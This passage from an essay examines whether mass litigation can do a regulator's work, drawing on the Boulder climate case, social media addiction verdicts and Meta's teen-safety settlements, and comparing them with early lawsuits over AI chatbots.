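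The companies that Boulder is suing argue that a large enough award of damages would control their conduct as a regulation does, so Boulder is really trying to regulate emissions. This matters for anyone who hopes that lawsuits can replace an agency, because the better damages work as a deterrent, the stronger the argument looks. Alejandro Camacho, a law professor quoted by Legal Planet, an environmental law blog, replies that an award doesn't set a standard that binds anyone outside the case. He also cites *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee*, in which the Supreme Court upheld punitive damages under state law against a nuclear company that federal officials already regulated.

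Camacho warns that a broad victory for the oil companies could provide a template for blocking state suits over other diffuse harms that cross borders. Those harms might include ones from AI models, which people use in every state.

In September 2025, the federal government told the Supreme Court that the Clean Air Act displaces Boulder's claims. Five months later, the Environmental Protection Agency gave up the government's main tool for regulating greenhouse gases by withdrawing the finding behind its regulation of them under that Act, as Mondaq's *Supreme Court Grants Certiorari in Boulder Climate Case* recounts. If both positions prevail, the Act will block the lawsuits even though the agency isn't using it to regulate those gases. A bill in Congress would go further and give fossil fuel companies immunity from climate claims.

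### Social media

The social media cases are the closest to the chatbot suits, and private plaintiffs have done better in them. On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M., who had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11. Meta owed 70 percent and Google the rest. According to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), the jury had to decide whether her compulsive use was a "substantial factor" in her depression and anxiety, so she didn't have to prove that the apps were the only cause. Her lawyers challenged features such as endless scrolling rather than other users' posts, which helped them get around Section 230.

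The $6 million verdict is a trivial sum for companies worth trillions, but the case was a test for thousands of others. If all 3,000 or so cases in the California proceeding were worth as much, the total would be $18 billion. One verdict is a very small sample, however, and the companies have since avoided more by settling. Bansal (2026), in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*, describes two teenagers whose cases were due before a Los Angeles jury in early November. TikTok and YouTube settled with them first, then Meta, and finally Snap on the morning of November 2. The terms are confidential. Eric Goldman, a law professor, told Bansal that such settlements defeat the purpose of test cases because nobody learns what juries would do.

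Governments have won much larger sums. In New Mexico, a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about safety. In August a judge found that the company had also created a public nuisance and ordered it to pay another $567 million into a fund for teenagers' mental health. Meta argued that it hadn't interfered with any public right, such as the right to clean air or water. The judge compared the harm to pollution because it spread from the apps to families, schools, hospitals and the police.

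His order already covers some AI. It requires Meta to stop its chatbots from having romantic or sexualized conversations with children in New Mexico (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*). But he refused to order changes to Meta's algorithms, endless scrolling or autoplay, partly because that might violate the First Amendment. Meta plans to appeal.

On August 26, days into a trial in California, Meta settled with most of the other states. It will pay $12 billion over ten years, or about $1.2 billion a year, which is less than 1 percent of its annual revenue. Fortune's *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement* (2026) reports that the states had said penalties could reach hundreds of billions. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion.

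The changes to Meta's apps are more impressive than the money. Teenagers will generally get two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined and no access between midnight and 6 a.m., according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Most of the obligations last ten years. An independent auditor, who can examine Meta's data and question its staff, reports to a committee of attorneys general. This arrangement resembles a small, weak agency. The auditor's recommendations are mostly not binding, and the public probably won't see the underlying data, according to Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*. Private people can't sue if Meta breaks the agreement, though they keep the claims they already had.

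The deal also addresses a problem that Gabriel Weil thinks tort law can't solve: a company that becomes more careful may lose business to its rivals. Meta will pay about $5 billion more, and limit teenagers' use further, if YouTube, TikTok and Snap become subject to equivalent rules through a settlement, a new law or a verified voluntary commitment. Meta therefore has a reason to want stricter rules for the whole industry, although the extra $5 billion also gives it a reason to oppose them.

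### Whether mass litigation did a legislature's work

The table shows how long each of these harms lasted before a major settlement. The starting points are debatable because nobody knows exactly when a diffuse harm begins.

| | Starting point | Largest settlement | Years between them | Who obtained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | Studies link smoking to lung cancer, 1950 | 1998 | 48 | States |
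| Opioids | Launch of OxyContin, 1996 | 2021 | 25 | States and local governments |
| Climate change | Hansen's testimony, 1988 | None | 38 so far | Nobody |
| Social media | Launch of Instagram, 2010 | 2026 | 16 | States |

An optimist can argue that mass litigation got results when legislatures didn't. In 2024 the Senate passed a children's online safety bill 91 to 3, but it died in the House. In 2026 Meta accepted limits that, Zweifel-Keegan argues in *A view from DC*, lawmakers had long wanted but could not impose. The tobacco settlement also restricted cigarette marketing for more than a decade before Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco in 2009.

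Platformer, a technology newsletter, objects that Congress, rather than social media companies, should decide questions such as whether apps may send teenagers notifications at night. A settlement binds only the companies that sign it, and the public has no vote on its terms. That is a fair criticism of the process, but it doesn't show that teenagers would have been better off waiting for Congress.

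The stronger objection is that the relief came late and public plaintiffs won most of it. Governments succeeded because, unlike private plaintiffs, they could add up the costs of a whole population and collect penalties under consumer protection laws without proving who was injured.

Private lawyers still deserve some of the credit. States hired them to bring the tobacco cases, and the lawyers for three of those states received more than $8 billion in fees. The verdict in K.G.M.'s case came five months before Meta's big settlement and probably made Meta more afraid of juries. Companies' total payments to individual social media users are secret, so they may be larger than they appear. But private lawyers got nationwide changes in conduct mainly when an attorney general was their client.

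Suits over chatbots have started much sooner. Adam Raine's parents sued less than three years after ChatGPT's launch, and ten states, including California, had sued OpenAI within four years. Bernard and Hendrix point out that the October complaints reuse arguments from the cases against Meta, such as the claim that a company designed its product to make users dependent. These lawyers don't have to spend decades developing a legal theory, so a settlement over children and chatbots could come far faster than the one over Instagram.

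Lawsuits won't help much with harms to elections or jobs. Public nuisance law might cover an AI system that deceived voters, but a court order against false political speech would face serious First Amendment problems. If AI replaced workers in a state and reduced its tax revenue, the state would have no wrongful act to sue over, even if it could calculate the exact loss.
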